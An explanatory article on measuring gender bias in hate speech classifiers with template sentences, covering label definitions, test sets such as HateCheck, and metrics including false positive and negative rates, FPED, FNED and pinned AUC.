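# Testing hate speech classifiers for gender bias with template sentences

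## What does it mean for a hate speech classifier to be biased about women?

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a text is abusive. Social media companies, newspapers and researchers use classifiers because people post far more comments than moderators can read. Most classifiers learn from examples. People label thousands of comments as abusive or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its output mostly matches their labels. The program can also learn unintended associations, including some with words for women. It may treat the word "woman" as evidence of abuse and flag harmless sentences that contain it. It may also miss hateful sentences about women that it would catch if they were about another group. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested for both faults by writing sentence templates, filling them with words such as "woman" and "man",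 and comparing the classifier's errors.

### From text to decision

The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

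A user sends Perspective a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. To turn scores into decisions, the user has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, and treat every text that scores above it as toxic. Jigsaw offered some guidance on thresholds, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers chose them study by study and often did not report them.

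The threshold determines whether a difference in scores changes which sentences are flagged. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports a toxicity score of 0.235 for the unfinished sentence "The women are meant to be" and 0.113 for the same words about "the males". A threshold of 0.5 would flag neither sentence, while a threshold of 0.2 would flag only the one about women.

Once there is a threshold, counting errors is simple. The figures below are invented.

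| Comments | Total | Flagged | Passed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, mentioning women | 100 | 30 | 70 | false positive rate 30% |
| Abusive, mentioning women | 100 | 90 | 10 | false negative rate 10% |
| Harmless, mentioning men | 100 | 10 | 90 | false positive rate 10% |
| Abusive, mentioning men | 100 | 70 | 30 | false negative rate 30% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of abusive comments that it misses. This imaginary classifier is right about 160 of the 200 comments that mention women and 160 of the 200 that mention men, so its accuracy is 80% for both. Yet it is three times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it mentions women, and three times as likely to miss an abusive one if it mentions men. Raising the threshold would reduce false positives and increase false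 negatives.

Real classifiers with similar overall scores can also differ in this way. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) compared several systems on Arabic YouTube comments that native speakers had labelled as sexist or not. On an overall measure from 0 to 1, the general-purpose language model GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.81, and AraBERT, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the task, scored 0.79. But GPT-5.6 Terra labelled 24% more comments as sexist than the annotators' majority did, including religious advice on modesty, while AraBERT labelled 5% fewer and missed the subtler cases.

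A third measure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two abusive texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The abusive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of an abusive text with a harmless one, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a classifier can have a high AUC and still make many errors at a badly placed threshold.

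### What the labels mean

Whether a classifier has made an error depends on which label it is meant to predict, and studies in this field use at least six: toxic, offensive, abusive, hateful, sexist and misogynous.

Jigsaw calls a comment "toxic" if it is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion, whether or not it is about a group. "Offensive" and "abusive" are similarly broad, and people have trouble telling them apart. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) told their annotators that offensive language was rude or vulgar language meant to insult a target, and that abusive language was hurtful language that debases someone or shows intense emotion. The annotators confused the two so often that the researchers merged them, together with "aggressive", into one label,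 "abusive".

They kept "hateful" separate because it covers only attacks on people for their race, religion, gender or a similar attribute. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a widely used set of test sentences, likewise defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. By that definition, "You make me sick" is abuse but not hate speech, while "You women make me sick" is both.

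"Sexist" is broader in another way. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023), a competition in detecting sexism, uses the word for any abuse of women based on their gender, implicit or explicit, including backhanded compliments such as "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished". Misogyny is narrower and means expressions of hate towards women. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) labels misogyny, which involves hostility or contempt, separately from stereotyping, which generalises about women without open hostility. The sentence about flowers would presumably be labelled as stereotyping in that dataset.

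A sentence that speaks kindly of women can still be sexist, which complicates writing harmless test sentences. Under Bazaid and Zubiaga's guidelines, praising a successful woman is not sexist, but saying that a woman is a jewel whom a man must guard and protect is.

The wording of the definition also changes the error counts. Bazaid and Zubiaga had GPT-5.6 Terra classify the same comments under two definitions of sexism, a gender-neutral one and the one their annotators had used, which concerns women only. The model made about 270 false positives with the neutral definition and about 235, or 13% fewer, with the annotators' definition. Part of the difference came from comments that criticised men. The model could reasonably flag these under the neutral definition, and they count as errors only because the labels follow the annotators' definition.

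Researchers can use the same tweets to train classifiers for different tasks by grouping the labels differently. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) trained classifiers on the tweets of Founta and colleagues, and treated "abusive" and "hateful" as a single category to detect. In *HateCheck*, Röttger and colleagues used data from the same source but counted only "hateful" tweets as the target, and grouped "abusive" tweets with the harmless ones. A classifier that lets through an abusive but not hateful tweet is therefore wrong under Park and colleagues' labels but right under those in *HateCheck*. Any comparison of "bias about women" across the two papers has to allow for this difference.

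### Two opposite faults

The standard example of a false positive comes from Park and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on a collection of sexist tweets labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist. The corresponding false negative is a sentence like "I hate women" that a classifier fails to flag. Current systems still make errors of this kind. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) lists "Women are just so sickening" among the hateful sentences that the language model Hy4 did not flag.

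False positives harm people who wrote harmless comments, often with good reason to talk about women. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) points to people who disclose their identity or report hate speech they have faced, because their posts contain words that a classifier may have learned to associate with abuse. A woman who describes being harassed may have her post removed, and so may someone who quotes hate speech to respond to it.

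False negatives harm the women whom the abuse targets and others who read it. Kirk and colleagues say that online sexism can make whole spaces unwelcoming to women. A classifier that catches attacks on other groups but misses the same attacks on women also raises a question of equal treatment. Röttger and colleagues warn that such classifiers may entrench differences in the protection that groups receive.

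If the word "woman" raises every score, more harmless sentences about women will cross the threshold and fewer hateful ones will fall below it. If the word lowers every score, the reverse happens. A study that reports only one kind of error can therefore miss the change in the other.

### A biased classifier and an unfair use of it

Most of this research uses the definition of bias from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017). They note that every classifier is biased by design (for example, a toxicity classifier is supposed to give toxic comments higher scores), so they define only unintended bias. They start with a general idea from fairness research, that a model is biased if it performs better for some demographic groups than for others. They narrow this to performance on comments *about* different groups, and then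 to performance on comments that contain particular words, which can be counted. Their final definition is that a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments that contain some identity terms (words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "woman") than on comments that contain others.

This definition only compares groups, so a classifier can count as unbiased by performing equally badly for all of them. Röttger and colleagues tested a commercial moderation tool, SiftNinja, whose accuracy on their sentences was 23% for women and between 23% and 28% for the six other groups. The tool showed very little unintended bias, but it missed nearly all the hate speech.

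Dixon and colleagues also separate bias from unfairness. Bias is a property of the model; unfairness is a harm that people suffer when someone puts the model to use. They imagine a classifier that gives high toxicity scores to comments with the word "gay" whether or not the comments are toxic, and a website that might use it in three ways:

- The site deletes every comment above the threshold. Discussing any topic where the word "gay" comes up naturally becomes harder, which is unfair to the people who want to write about it.
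- The site sorts comments by score, and moderators review the highest first, before publication. Now comments with "gay" may appear sooner, and the unfairness is to everybody else, who has to wait.
- Moderators review the comments in groups, and the site publishes each group all at once. The bias is still there, but it may have no unfair effect on any writer.

All three cases are about false positives and the people who write comments. False negatives also affect the people whom the comments attack. Classifiers are used outside comment sections too. Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers that used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data for language models. A false positive there removes harmless writing about a group from the training data, rather than deleting someone's post.

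### How training data produces the bias

Dixon and colleagues trained their classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the test data, which came from the same source, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 640 training comments contained "gay", and about 370 of those, or 58%, were toxic. That would make "gay" a better predictor of toxicity than most words. Because the training data had too few harmless uses of the word to offset this association, the classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

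The problem has persisted. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested Perspective and other detectors on text written by language models. Among the texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508, many of them plainly friendly.

Much of the skew for words about women comes from how researchers collect data. Abuse is rare. Founta and colleagues estimate that it makes up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the label. Labelling a random sample would mean paying mostly for harmless tweets, so researchers search for abuse instead. Park and colleagues used sexist tweets that had been collected by searching Twitter for terms such as "feminazi". This kind of search finds many sexist tweets that mention women but few ordinary ones, which Park and colleagues suggest is the reason for the bias they found. A review of the field, *Divided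 by discipline?* (2024), notes that words for women are frequent throughout the datasets on sexism and misogyny, and that depending on such words leads to false positives.

Labels can also skew the data towards false negatives. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) found that racist and homophobic tweets were more likely to be classified as hate speech, while sexist tweets were generally classified as offensive. If a developer then uses that data to train a classifier to detect only hate speech, the classifier may learn not to flag much of the abuse of women. This mechanism is plausible but not demonstrated. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) names other possible sources of bias, including the mix of people who use a site and the prejudices of those who label its comments.

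### Why ordinary testing misses it

Developers usually judge a classifier on a held-out test set, which is made up of examples they kept out of training. These come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same skew. Dixon and colleagues held out 31,866 comments. If "gay" was as common there as in the training data, about 160 of them contained the word, roughly 92 toxic and 67 harmless. A classifier that used the shortcut of flagging all of these would score better than one that flagged none. Its 67 mistakes would be 0.2% of the test set, too few to make a visible difference to the overall score.

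Park and colleagues make the same point about gender, that a test set cannot reveal a bias if it follows the biased distribution of the training data. Testing for the bias requires a set in which "woman" and "man" appear equally often in harmless and in abusive sentences. Collected posts are seldom balanced this way, so researchers write the sentences themselves.

### The people mentioned and the people writing

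"Biased against women" could also mean that a classifier makes more mistakes on comments that women write. Identity terms do not test for this, because men also write sentences like "My sister is a good woman" and women can write about other things. Dixon and colleagues chose to look at words in the text partly because developers seldom know who the authors and readers are. Perspective takes no information about the speaker, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, but it can still treat groups of writers differently because of how they write. For example, it flags African-American English disproportionately often.

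When researchers know who wrote the texts, the results can be unexpected. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that detect emotion rather than abuse, using more than a million posts whose writers had labelled their own feelings. Error rates were consistently higher for texts by men. This doesn't imply a similar pattern in hate speech classifiers, but it shows why bias in how a classifier treats texts about women is a poor guide to bias in how it treats texts by women. A classifier could give identical scores to every pair of sentences about women and men and still wrongly flag more of the comments that women post, if women and men write about different things or in different ways.

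## How is a template test built?

Template tests in this field follow a design by Dixon and colleagues, and later researchers reused their published code. The researcher lists identity terms and writes sentence frames with a slot for one of them. Many frames have a second slot for a filler word, such as an adjective. The researcher decides which frames and fillers make a sentence abusive. A short program then generates every combination and labels each sentence as abusive or not. Ideally, other people check those labels before anyone runs a classifier on the sentences.

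### A small example

Two frames, two adjectives and two nouns are enough to show the procedure. These are modelled on the ones that Park and colleagues used.

| Frame | Adjective | With "woman" | With "man" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are a [adjective] [identity term] | great | You are a great woman | You are a great man | harmless |
| You are a [adjective] [identity term] | disgusting | You are a disgusting woman | You are a disgusting man | abusive |
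| Being a [identity term] is [adjective] | great | Being a woman is great | Being a man is great | harmless |
| Being a [identity term] is [adjective] | disgusting | Being a woman is disgusting | Being a man is disgusting | abusive |

The two sentences in each row differ by one word, so if a classifier flags only one of them, that word must be the reason. Each noun appears in two abusive sentences and two harmless ones, so neither noun helps to predict the label. A classifier that flagged every sentence with "woman" and no others would be wrong about four of the eight sentences, the two harmless ones about women and the two abusive ones about men.

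Even this tiny set shows how mechanical labelling can go wrong. Park and colleagues' list of offensive words also includes "awful". "Being a woman is awful" could be an insult or a woman's complaint about how people treat her.

### Choosing the words

Dixon and colleagues manually compiled a list of 51 common identity terms covering religion, nationality, age, sexuality and other categories. Their charts include "female" and "male" but not "woman" or "man", possibly because several of the frames need an adjective, as in "I am a female person, ask me anything". Park and colleagues wanted to test only gender, so they used pairs such as "woman" and "man".

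*Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection* (Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini, 2019) uses only words for women as the identity terms in its test of misogyny classifiers. The twelve terms are synonyms of "woman" from an online thesaurus and their plurals, excluding words that occurred fewer than three times in the paper's collection of tweets. It leaves out rare words such as "gentlewoman" because a classifier's response to a word absent from its training data may have causes other than bias, such as the way the software represents unfamiliar sentences.

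Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, wanted a gender-neutral partner for each male and female term, which made rare words harder to avoid. Some of their sets of three use common words, such as "sister, brother, sibling", but others include "nibling" (a niece or nephew) and "pibling" (an aunt or uncle). They acknowledge that few such words may have appeared in the classifiers' training data. If a classifier treats "niece" and "nibling" differently, the cause may be the rarity of "nibling" rather than gender.

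A list of identity terms made for one country may not suit another. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) compiled 85 Dutch terms instead of translating an American list. They included Moroccans, a large minority in the Netherlands, and left out Sikhs, who seldom feature in Dutch hate speech. Dutch adjectives change their endings to match the noun, so when a program swapped terms in real posts, it sometimes produced the wrong ending. It also turned "coming out as female" into "coming out as young". Bauer and colleagues got better results from a dictionary sorted by part of speech and type of identity, in which the only replacements for "woman" were "man" and "transgender", though it still turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina".

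### Writing the frames

Sobhani and colleagues published their full lists, so readers can work out where the sentences come from. The lists contain 13 nouns for women, 32 adjectives and 8 verbs, with equal numbers of abusive and harmless fillers.

| Frame | Combinations | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| You are a [adjective] [noun] | 32 × 13 | 416 |
| Being a [noun] is [adjective] | 32 × 13 | 416 |
| [verb] [noun] | 8 × 13 | 104 |
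| She is [adjective] | 32 | 32 |
| I am a [noun] | 13 | 13 |
| I hate [plural noun] | 13 | 13 |
| I [verb] her | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 1,002 |

The male and neutral terms bring the total to 3,006 sentences. Two frames supply 83% of them, so the test provides less evidence than the total suggests. If a classifier responds oddly to the frame "Being a ... is ...", hundreds of results will be affected. Some of the sentences, such as the harmless "Being a woman is gracious", are also strange because the program puts every adjective into every frame.

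In sets like this, the filler word almost always determines the label. A program that only searched for "disgusting", "stupid" and the other words on the abusive list would classify nearly every sentence correctly. This is acceptable if the only aim is to test whether the identity term changes the result. But a classifier can label these easy sentences correctly for every group and still treat the groups differently on harder ones.

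HateCheck, by Röttger and colleagues, is a harder test because its harmless sentences closely resemble its hateful ones. The researchers started with 59 things a hate speech classifier should be able to do, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They kept 29, of which 18 involve hateful sentences and 11 involve harmless ones. Some harmless sentences differ from a hateful one by a single word, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants". Others contain hostile words but reject them, such as "No [identity term] deserves to die" or "You have to stop calling [identity term] disgusting", so a program that searched for hostile words would fail on them.

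The lead author wrote most of the sentences in about three weeks, and two colleagues reviewed them. They average about nine words.

### Five test sets compared

| Test set | Sentences | Identity terms | Comparison group for women | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 77,000, half toxic | 51, including "female" and "male" | all the listed terms together | none, according to Röttger and colleagues |
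| Park and colleagues | 1,152, in 576 pairs | pairs such as "woman" and "man" | male terms | none described |
| Nozza and colleagues | 1,464, half misogynous | 12 words for women | other words for women | none described |
| Sobhani and colleagues | 3,006, half abusive | 15 sets of female, male and neutral terms, including pronouns | male and neutral terms | none described |
| HateCheck, by Röttger and colleagues | 3,728, of which 2,947 come from 421 frames filled for every group | terms for seven protected groups | trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants | five annotators per sentence |

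HateCheck's 421 shared frames are less balanced than the other sets. *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, which reuses them to test language models, counts 325 hateful frames and 96 harmless ones. For each group, a program that flagged every sentence would therefore be about 77% accurate, and one that flagged none would be about 23% accurate. Röttger and colleagues reported the same 23% accuracy for SiftNinja on sentences about women.

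The other 781 sentences in HateCheck can distort a comparison between groups, because many of them exist only for some groups. For example, the 81 harmless uses of slurs that a group has reclaimed don't cover all seven groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* shows the effect with the language model GLM-5.3-Flash. On all of HateCheck's harmless sentences, the model wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of these errors involved reclaimed slurs. On the shared frames, its false positive rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups.

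### Compared with whom?

The same classifier can look biased in one of these tests and unbiased in another. Suppose a hypothetical classifier wrongly flags 40% of harmless sentences containing any given word for women, 40% of those about Muslims, gay people and the other groups in HateCheck, and 10% of those about men. Park and colleagues' test would show a gap of 30 percentage points, while Nozza and colleagues' test and HateCheck would show none. All three results would be correct, because each test makes a different comparison.

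Comparing women with men comes closest to what most people mean by gender bias, and the words are easy to swap, at least in English. But a gap between the two groups doesn't show which one the classifier treats abnormally. It may flag sentences with "woman" too often or sentences with "man" too rarely. Sobhani and colleagues' neutral terms could help by providing a third point of reference, but some of them are rare words. "They" can also refer to one person or several, which Sobhani and colleagues suggest may confuse a classifier.

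A test that compares women with other protected groups measures whether a classifier protects women from hate speech as well as it protects Muslims or disabled people. This matters to a platform whose rules promise equal protection. But HateCheck has no sentences about men as a group, so it can't be used to test whether a classifier protects women less well than men.

Nozza and colleagues compare words for women with each other to see whether the classifier reacts to particular words rather than to their shared meaning. If it flags "appreciate women" but not "appreciate ladies", it is flawed, however it handles sentences about men. But a classifier that is equally biased against all twelve words will pass this test.

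Dixon and colleagues compare the classifier's result for each term with its result for the whole list, so the measured bias for "female" depends partly on which other terms are included. Adding twenty nationalities that the classifier handles well would have lowered the overall error rate, moving it closer to or further from the rate for "female" without any change in how the classifier treats that word. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) sorts fairness measures into three families by what they compare: pairs of groups, each group with a background, or all the groups at once.

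### Checking the labels

Röttger and colleagues criticise Dixon and colleagues for not validating their labels. For HateCheck, they trained ten annotators and had five of them judge whether each of the 3,901 draft sentences was hateful. The annotators' agreement was 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

At least four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label for all but 22 sentences. Röttger and colleagues removed all 173 sentences built from the same frames as those 22. Removing only the disputed sentences would have left uneven coverage. For example, if annotators had doubts about the version of a frame that mentioned women, the remaining set would have contained fewer attacks on women than on other groups.

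The high agreement results partly from how the set was designed. The annotators practised on 100 sentences and received individual feedback before they started. Röttger and colleagues had also left out kinds of speech, such as humour, on which their interviewees and earlier researchers disagreed. So a kappa of 0.93 is good evidence that the labels follow HateCheck's definition of hate speech, but weaker evidence that people not taught that definition would choose the same labels.

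The four language models tested in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* had not been taught HateCheck's definition of hate speech either. All four disagreed with HateCheck's label on 26 sentences, 24 of which were abuse aimed at individuals or at groups that HateCheck does not count as protected. One was "She should be killed", which HateCheck labels non-hateful and all the models classified as hate speech. The paper treats these cases as a disagreement about the definition, which seems right. Sobhani and colleagues, whose category is abuse in general, label "I hate her" as abusive.

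The correct label can also depend on the task. Nozza and colleagues label sentences of the form "[identity term] should be protected" as non-misogynous, which makes sense for misogyny. But Kirk and colleagues use a broader definition of sexism, under which "Women should be protected" could count as a backhanded compliment, so a sexism classifier would arguably be right to flag it.

Some wrong labels have little effect on a comparison. If "Being a woman is awful" and "Being a man is awful" are labeled hateful but are both harmless complaints, a classifier that correctly lets them through is charged with one false negative for each gender. This raises both error rates but creates no gap between them. A label that is right for one group and wrong for the other is more likely to distort the comparison.

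### "I hate men" and "I hate women"

Template tests normally give every version of a sentence the same label. Park and colleagues illustrate this with "He is happy" and "She is happy", which a good classifier should treat alike. Few people would object to that example, but it is less obvious that "I hate men" and "I hate women" must share a label.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg et al., 2018) uses the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for sentences that should not necessarily get the same result after a swap. Its example is the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first uses a common insult. Stereotypes can also make a pair asymmetric. "Women belong in the kitchen" repeats a familiar demand, while "Men belong in the kitchen" sounds more like a joke about it. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal scores for such pairs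 can harm the more vulnerable group, because a classifier could meet the requirement by becoming more lenient towards the real insult.

For "I hate men", the answer depends on the definition:

- **Toxicity.** Both sentences are rude and likely to drive people out of a discussion, so both should count as toxic.
- **Hate speech, as HateCheck defines it.** Both are hateful. The definition protects people on the basis of sex, which covers men, even though HateCheck doesn't test for hatred of men.
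- **Sexism, as Kirk and colleagues define it.** Only "I hate women" is sexist. It is one of their listed examples, and their definition covers only abuse directed at women.
- **Misogyny.** Only "I hate women" can be misogynous.

Under the last two definitions, a test with identical labels for men and women makes a correct classifier look biased. For example, given 100 abusive and 100 harmless sentences about each gender, a perfect sexism classifier would flag all the abusive sentences about women and none of those about men. The test would count the unflagged abusive sentences about men as errors, giving a false negative rate of 0% for women and 100% for men, a gap caused entirely by the labels.

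This problem may affect published results. Park and colleagues trained some of their classifiers on tweets labelled as sexist or not, and presumably few with the sexist label attack men. A classifier trained on them might well miss "I hate men", and it is debatable whether that is a fault. Sobhani and colleagues used tweets from the same source, including the racist ones, so the same doubt applies to some of their results. False positives are still faults, since "You are a good woman" is not sexist under any of these definitions.

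Relabeling the sentences about men would not fix the comparison. If "I hate men" counted as non-sexist, there would be no sexist sentences about men, and so no false negative rate to compare with the rate for women. One alternative is to compare women and men only on harmless sentences. Garg and colleagues also concentrate on harmless comments, because they expect fewer asymmetric pairs there, since swapping the identity term in a harmless comment will usually produce another harmless comment. But a test limited to harmless sentences can't measure missed abuse, which is half of the problem. Another option is to compare words for women with each other, so that one definition of misogyny fits every sentence, but this excludes men from the test.

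Comparisons between protected groups can be asymmetric too. HateCheck includes "I really am just going to murder that woman" and the same sentence with "that trans person", and labels both as hateful. "Woman" is an everyday way to refer to someone, so "that woman" may just identify a person the speaker is angry with, while "that trans person" draws more attention to the group. At least four of the five annotators accepted the label for each version, so the test is consistent with its own definition. Still, someone could reasonably see more group hatred in the second sentence.

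The safest way to get identical labels is to write frames that are equally hostile whoever the target is, such as "[identity term] are scum". But a test built this way leaves out abuse that only makes sense when aimed at women. Röttger and colleagues say that HateCheck doesn't cover misogynistic tropes. In Kirk and colleagues' training data, 44% of the sexist comments were subtler forms of sexism, such as stereotypes and backhanded compliments, casual uses of gendered insults, or defences of the mistreatment of women, rather than threats or open attacks. Their guidelines count it as sexist when a man tells his girlfriend that she doesn't understand the science of period pain, and there is no equivalent sentence about men to compare it with.

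## How is the gap between groups calculated?

A template test produces hundreds or thousands of scores. Researchers use several formulas to reduce them to a few numbers, and each formula can miss faults that another reveals.

A small invented example shows the differences. Suppose a test has 20 harmless frames and 20 abusive ones, each filled once with "women" and once with "men". The classifier gives each of the 80 sentences one of five scores:

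| Sentences | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, about women | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Harmless, about men | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Abusive, about women | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Abusive, about men | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier flags every sentence that scores 0.7 or 0.9. That includes 8 of the 20 harmless sentences about women and 3 of the 20 about men, so the false positive rates are 0.40 and 0.15. It misses 2 of the 20 abusive sentences about women and 6 of the 20 about men, so the false negative rates are 0.10 and 0.30. Sentences about women tend to score higher, whether or not they are abusive.

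### FPED and FNED

The oldest measures in this field are the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED), which Dixon and colleagues introduced. To calculate FPED, take the false positive rate for the whole test set, find how far each identity term's own rate is from it, and add up the distances:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over every term t

FNED is the same sum with false negative rates. Both are zero if the classifier has the same error rates for every term.

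In the example, the classifier flags 11 of the 40 harmless sentences, so the overall rate is 0.275. The rate for women, 0.40, is 0.125 above that, and the rate for men, 0.15, is 0.125 below it, so FPED is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, which is the difference between the two rates. The same is true of any two groups, whatever their sizes, because the overall rate lies between the two groups' rates and the distances on either side add up to the difference between them. Park and colleagues compared only male and female terms, so their FPED and FNED values are the differences between the two groups' error rates.

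The absolute values remove the direction of the bias. The example has an FPED of 0.25 and an FNED of 0.20. A second classifier with the same false positive rates but the false negative rates exchanged, so that it misses 30% of the abuse of women and 10% of the abuse of men, would have the same scores. But the first classifier flags sentences about women too readily, while the second makes more errors of both kinds about them. Park and colleagues had to state separately in the text that the bias in their results was towards female words. *C2PO* (2025), which tests language models, adds FPED and FNED into a single "bias" score, which also removes the distinction between flagging harmless sentences and missing abuse.

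The sums also grow with the number of terms. If the test used ten words for women and ten for men, with the same error rates as before, each of the 20 terms would be 0.125 from the overall rate. FPED would then be 2.5 instead of 0.25, although the classifier had not changed. Dividing by the number of terms gives 0.125 in both cases. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* criticises FPED and FNED for lacking this correction, and notes that many papers use only these metrics.

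Dixon and colleagues' totals are hard to interpret. They report an FPED of 74.13 for their original classifier, but they used 51 terms and each distance can be at most 1, so the total for a single run can't exceed 51. They trained each classifier ten times, so the total probably covers all ten runs. If so, the average distance was about 0.15 per term in each run.

FPED and FNED don't mean much without the error rates themselves, because a useless classifier can get a perfect score of zero on both. For example, a classifier that flags every sentence has a false positive rate of 1 and a false negative rate of 0 for every group, so neither rate differs between groups.

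Finally, chance makes both measures too large. Suppose a classifier's true false positive rate is 0.275 for both women and men. If it is tested on 20 sentences about each, it will seldom make the same number of errors for both. FPED ignores the sign of the difference, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel out over repeated tests. If the errors are independent, FPED will average about 0.11 despite the lack of bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that the average absolute distance from the mean is too high for the same reason. When every term has equally many sentences, that average is FPED divided by the number of terms. In their simulations, they divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, and the exaggeration grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. FPED is therefore unreliable when it is calculated from a long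 list of terms with few sentences each.

### Choosing the threshold

FPED and FNED also depend on the threshold. These are the results for the same 80 scores at three thresholds:

| Threshold | FPR, women | FPR, men | FPED | FNR, women | FNR, men | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

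At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags no harmless sentences, so the gap in false positives disappears, while the gap in false negatives (missed abuse) is at its largest. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), a general study of fairness measures, also reports that as the threshold rose, the gap in false positive rates approached zero and the gap in false negative rates approached one.

Dixon et al. and Park et al. both used the equal error rate threshold, the point at which a classifier's false positive and false negative rates are the same. In the invented example, the two rates are never exactly equal, but they are closest at a threshold of 0.6, where the overall rates are 0.275 and 0.20. Using this rule prevents researchers from picking whichever threshold gives the most striking result, and makes it fairer to compare classifiers whose scores are on different scales.

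The researcher still has to choose which sentences to set the threshold on. Dixon and colleagues set theirs on ordinary held-out comments and then applied it to the templates. A developer would probably do the same, so the results give some indication of how the classifier would behave in use. But template sentences are short and blunt, and their scores may be concentrated in a different range from those of real comments. A small change in the threshold could then change the classification of many of them at once. A website that uses a stricter or more lenient threshold than the researcher may also have a different gap from the published one, so reporting the gap at several thresholds, as in the table above, is more informative.

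### Pinned AUC

Websites that only sort comments by score don't need a threshold. Dixon and colleagues therefore wanted a measure based on the scores themselves, and AUC is the obvious candidate.

Calculating AUC separately for each group doesn't show the gap, however. In the example, there are 400 ways to pair an abusive sentence about women with a harmless one about women. The abusive sentence scores higher in 356 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUC is 0.89. For men it is also 0.89. The classifier ranks sentences equally well within each group, but neither AUC reflects that one group's scores are higher overall.

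Dixon and colleagues illustrated this with invented scores for comments containing "tall", "average" and "short", where both the toxic and the harmless comments with "short" scored much too high. The AUC was 0.93 for each word's comments separately, but 0.79 for all the comments together. From that drop, a reader could tell that something was wrong but not which word was responsible.

Their solution was pinned AUC. A group's pinned AUC is the AUC on a sample of texts about that group combined with an equally large sample from the whole test set. The scores were 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short", which correctly identified "short" as the group that differed.

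In 2019 the same researchers, joined by a colleague, recommended that people use other measures instead. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed that pinned AUC is really an average of four different AUCs. In the example these are easy to list, if the second sample comes only from the sentences about men:

| Abusive sentence about | Harmless sentence about | AUC |
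|---|---|---|
| women | women | 0.89 |
| men | men | 0.89 |
| men | women | 0.75 |
| women | men | 0.96 |

Each row covers 400 pairings, so the four rows have equal weight, and the pinned AUC is their average, 0.87. The bias appears mainly in the third row, where harmless sentences about women often score as high as abusive sentences about men.

The weights are equal only if both groups have the same proportion of abusive texts. Suppose someone keeps the same classifier but deletes half of the harmless sentences about women, evenly across the scores, and takes a representative 30 of the sentences about men to match the 30 remaining sentences about women. The third row now covers 17% of the pairings instead of 25%, and the pinned AUC rises to 0.89. Deleting half of the abusive sentences about women instead would lower it to 0.85.

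Borkan and colleagues tested the first version of the Perspective classifier after deleting a random half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay". They repeated this 100 times. On average, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which made the classifier look less biased.

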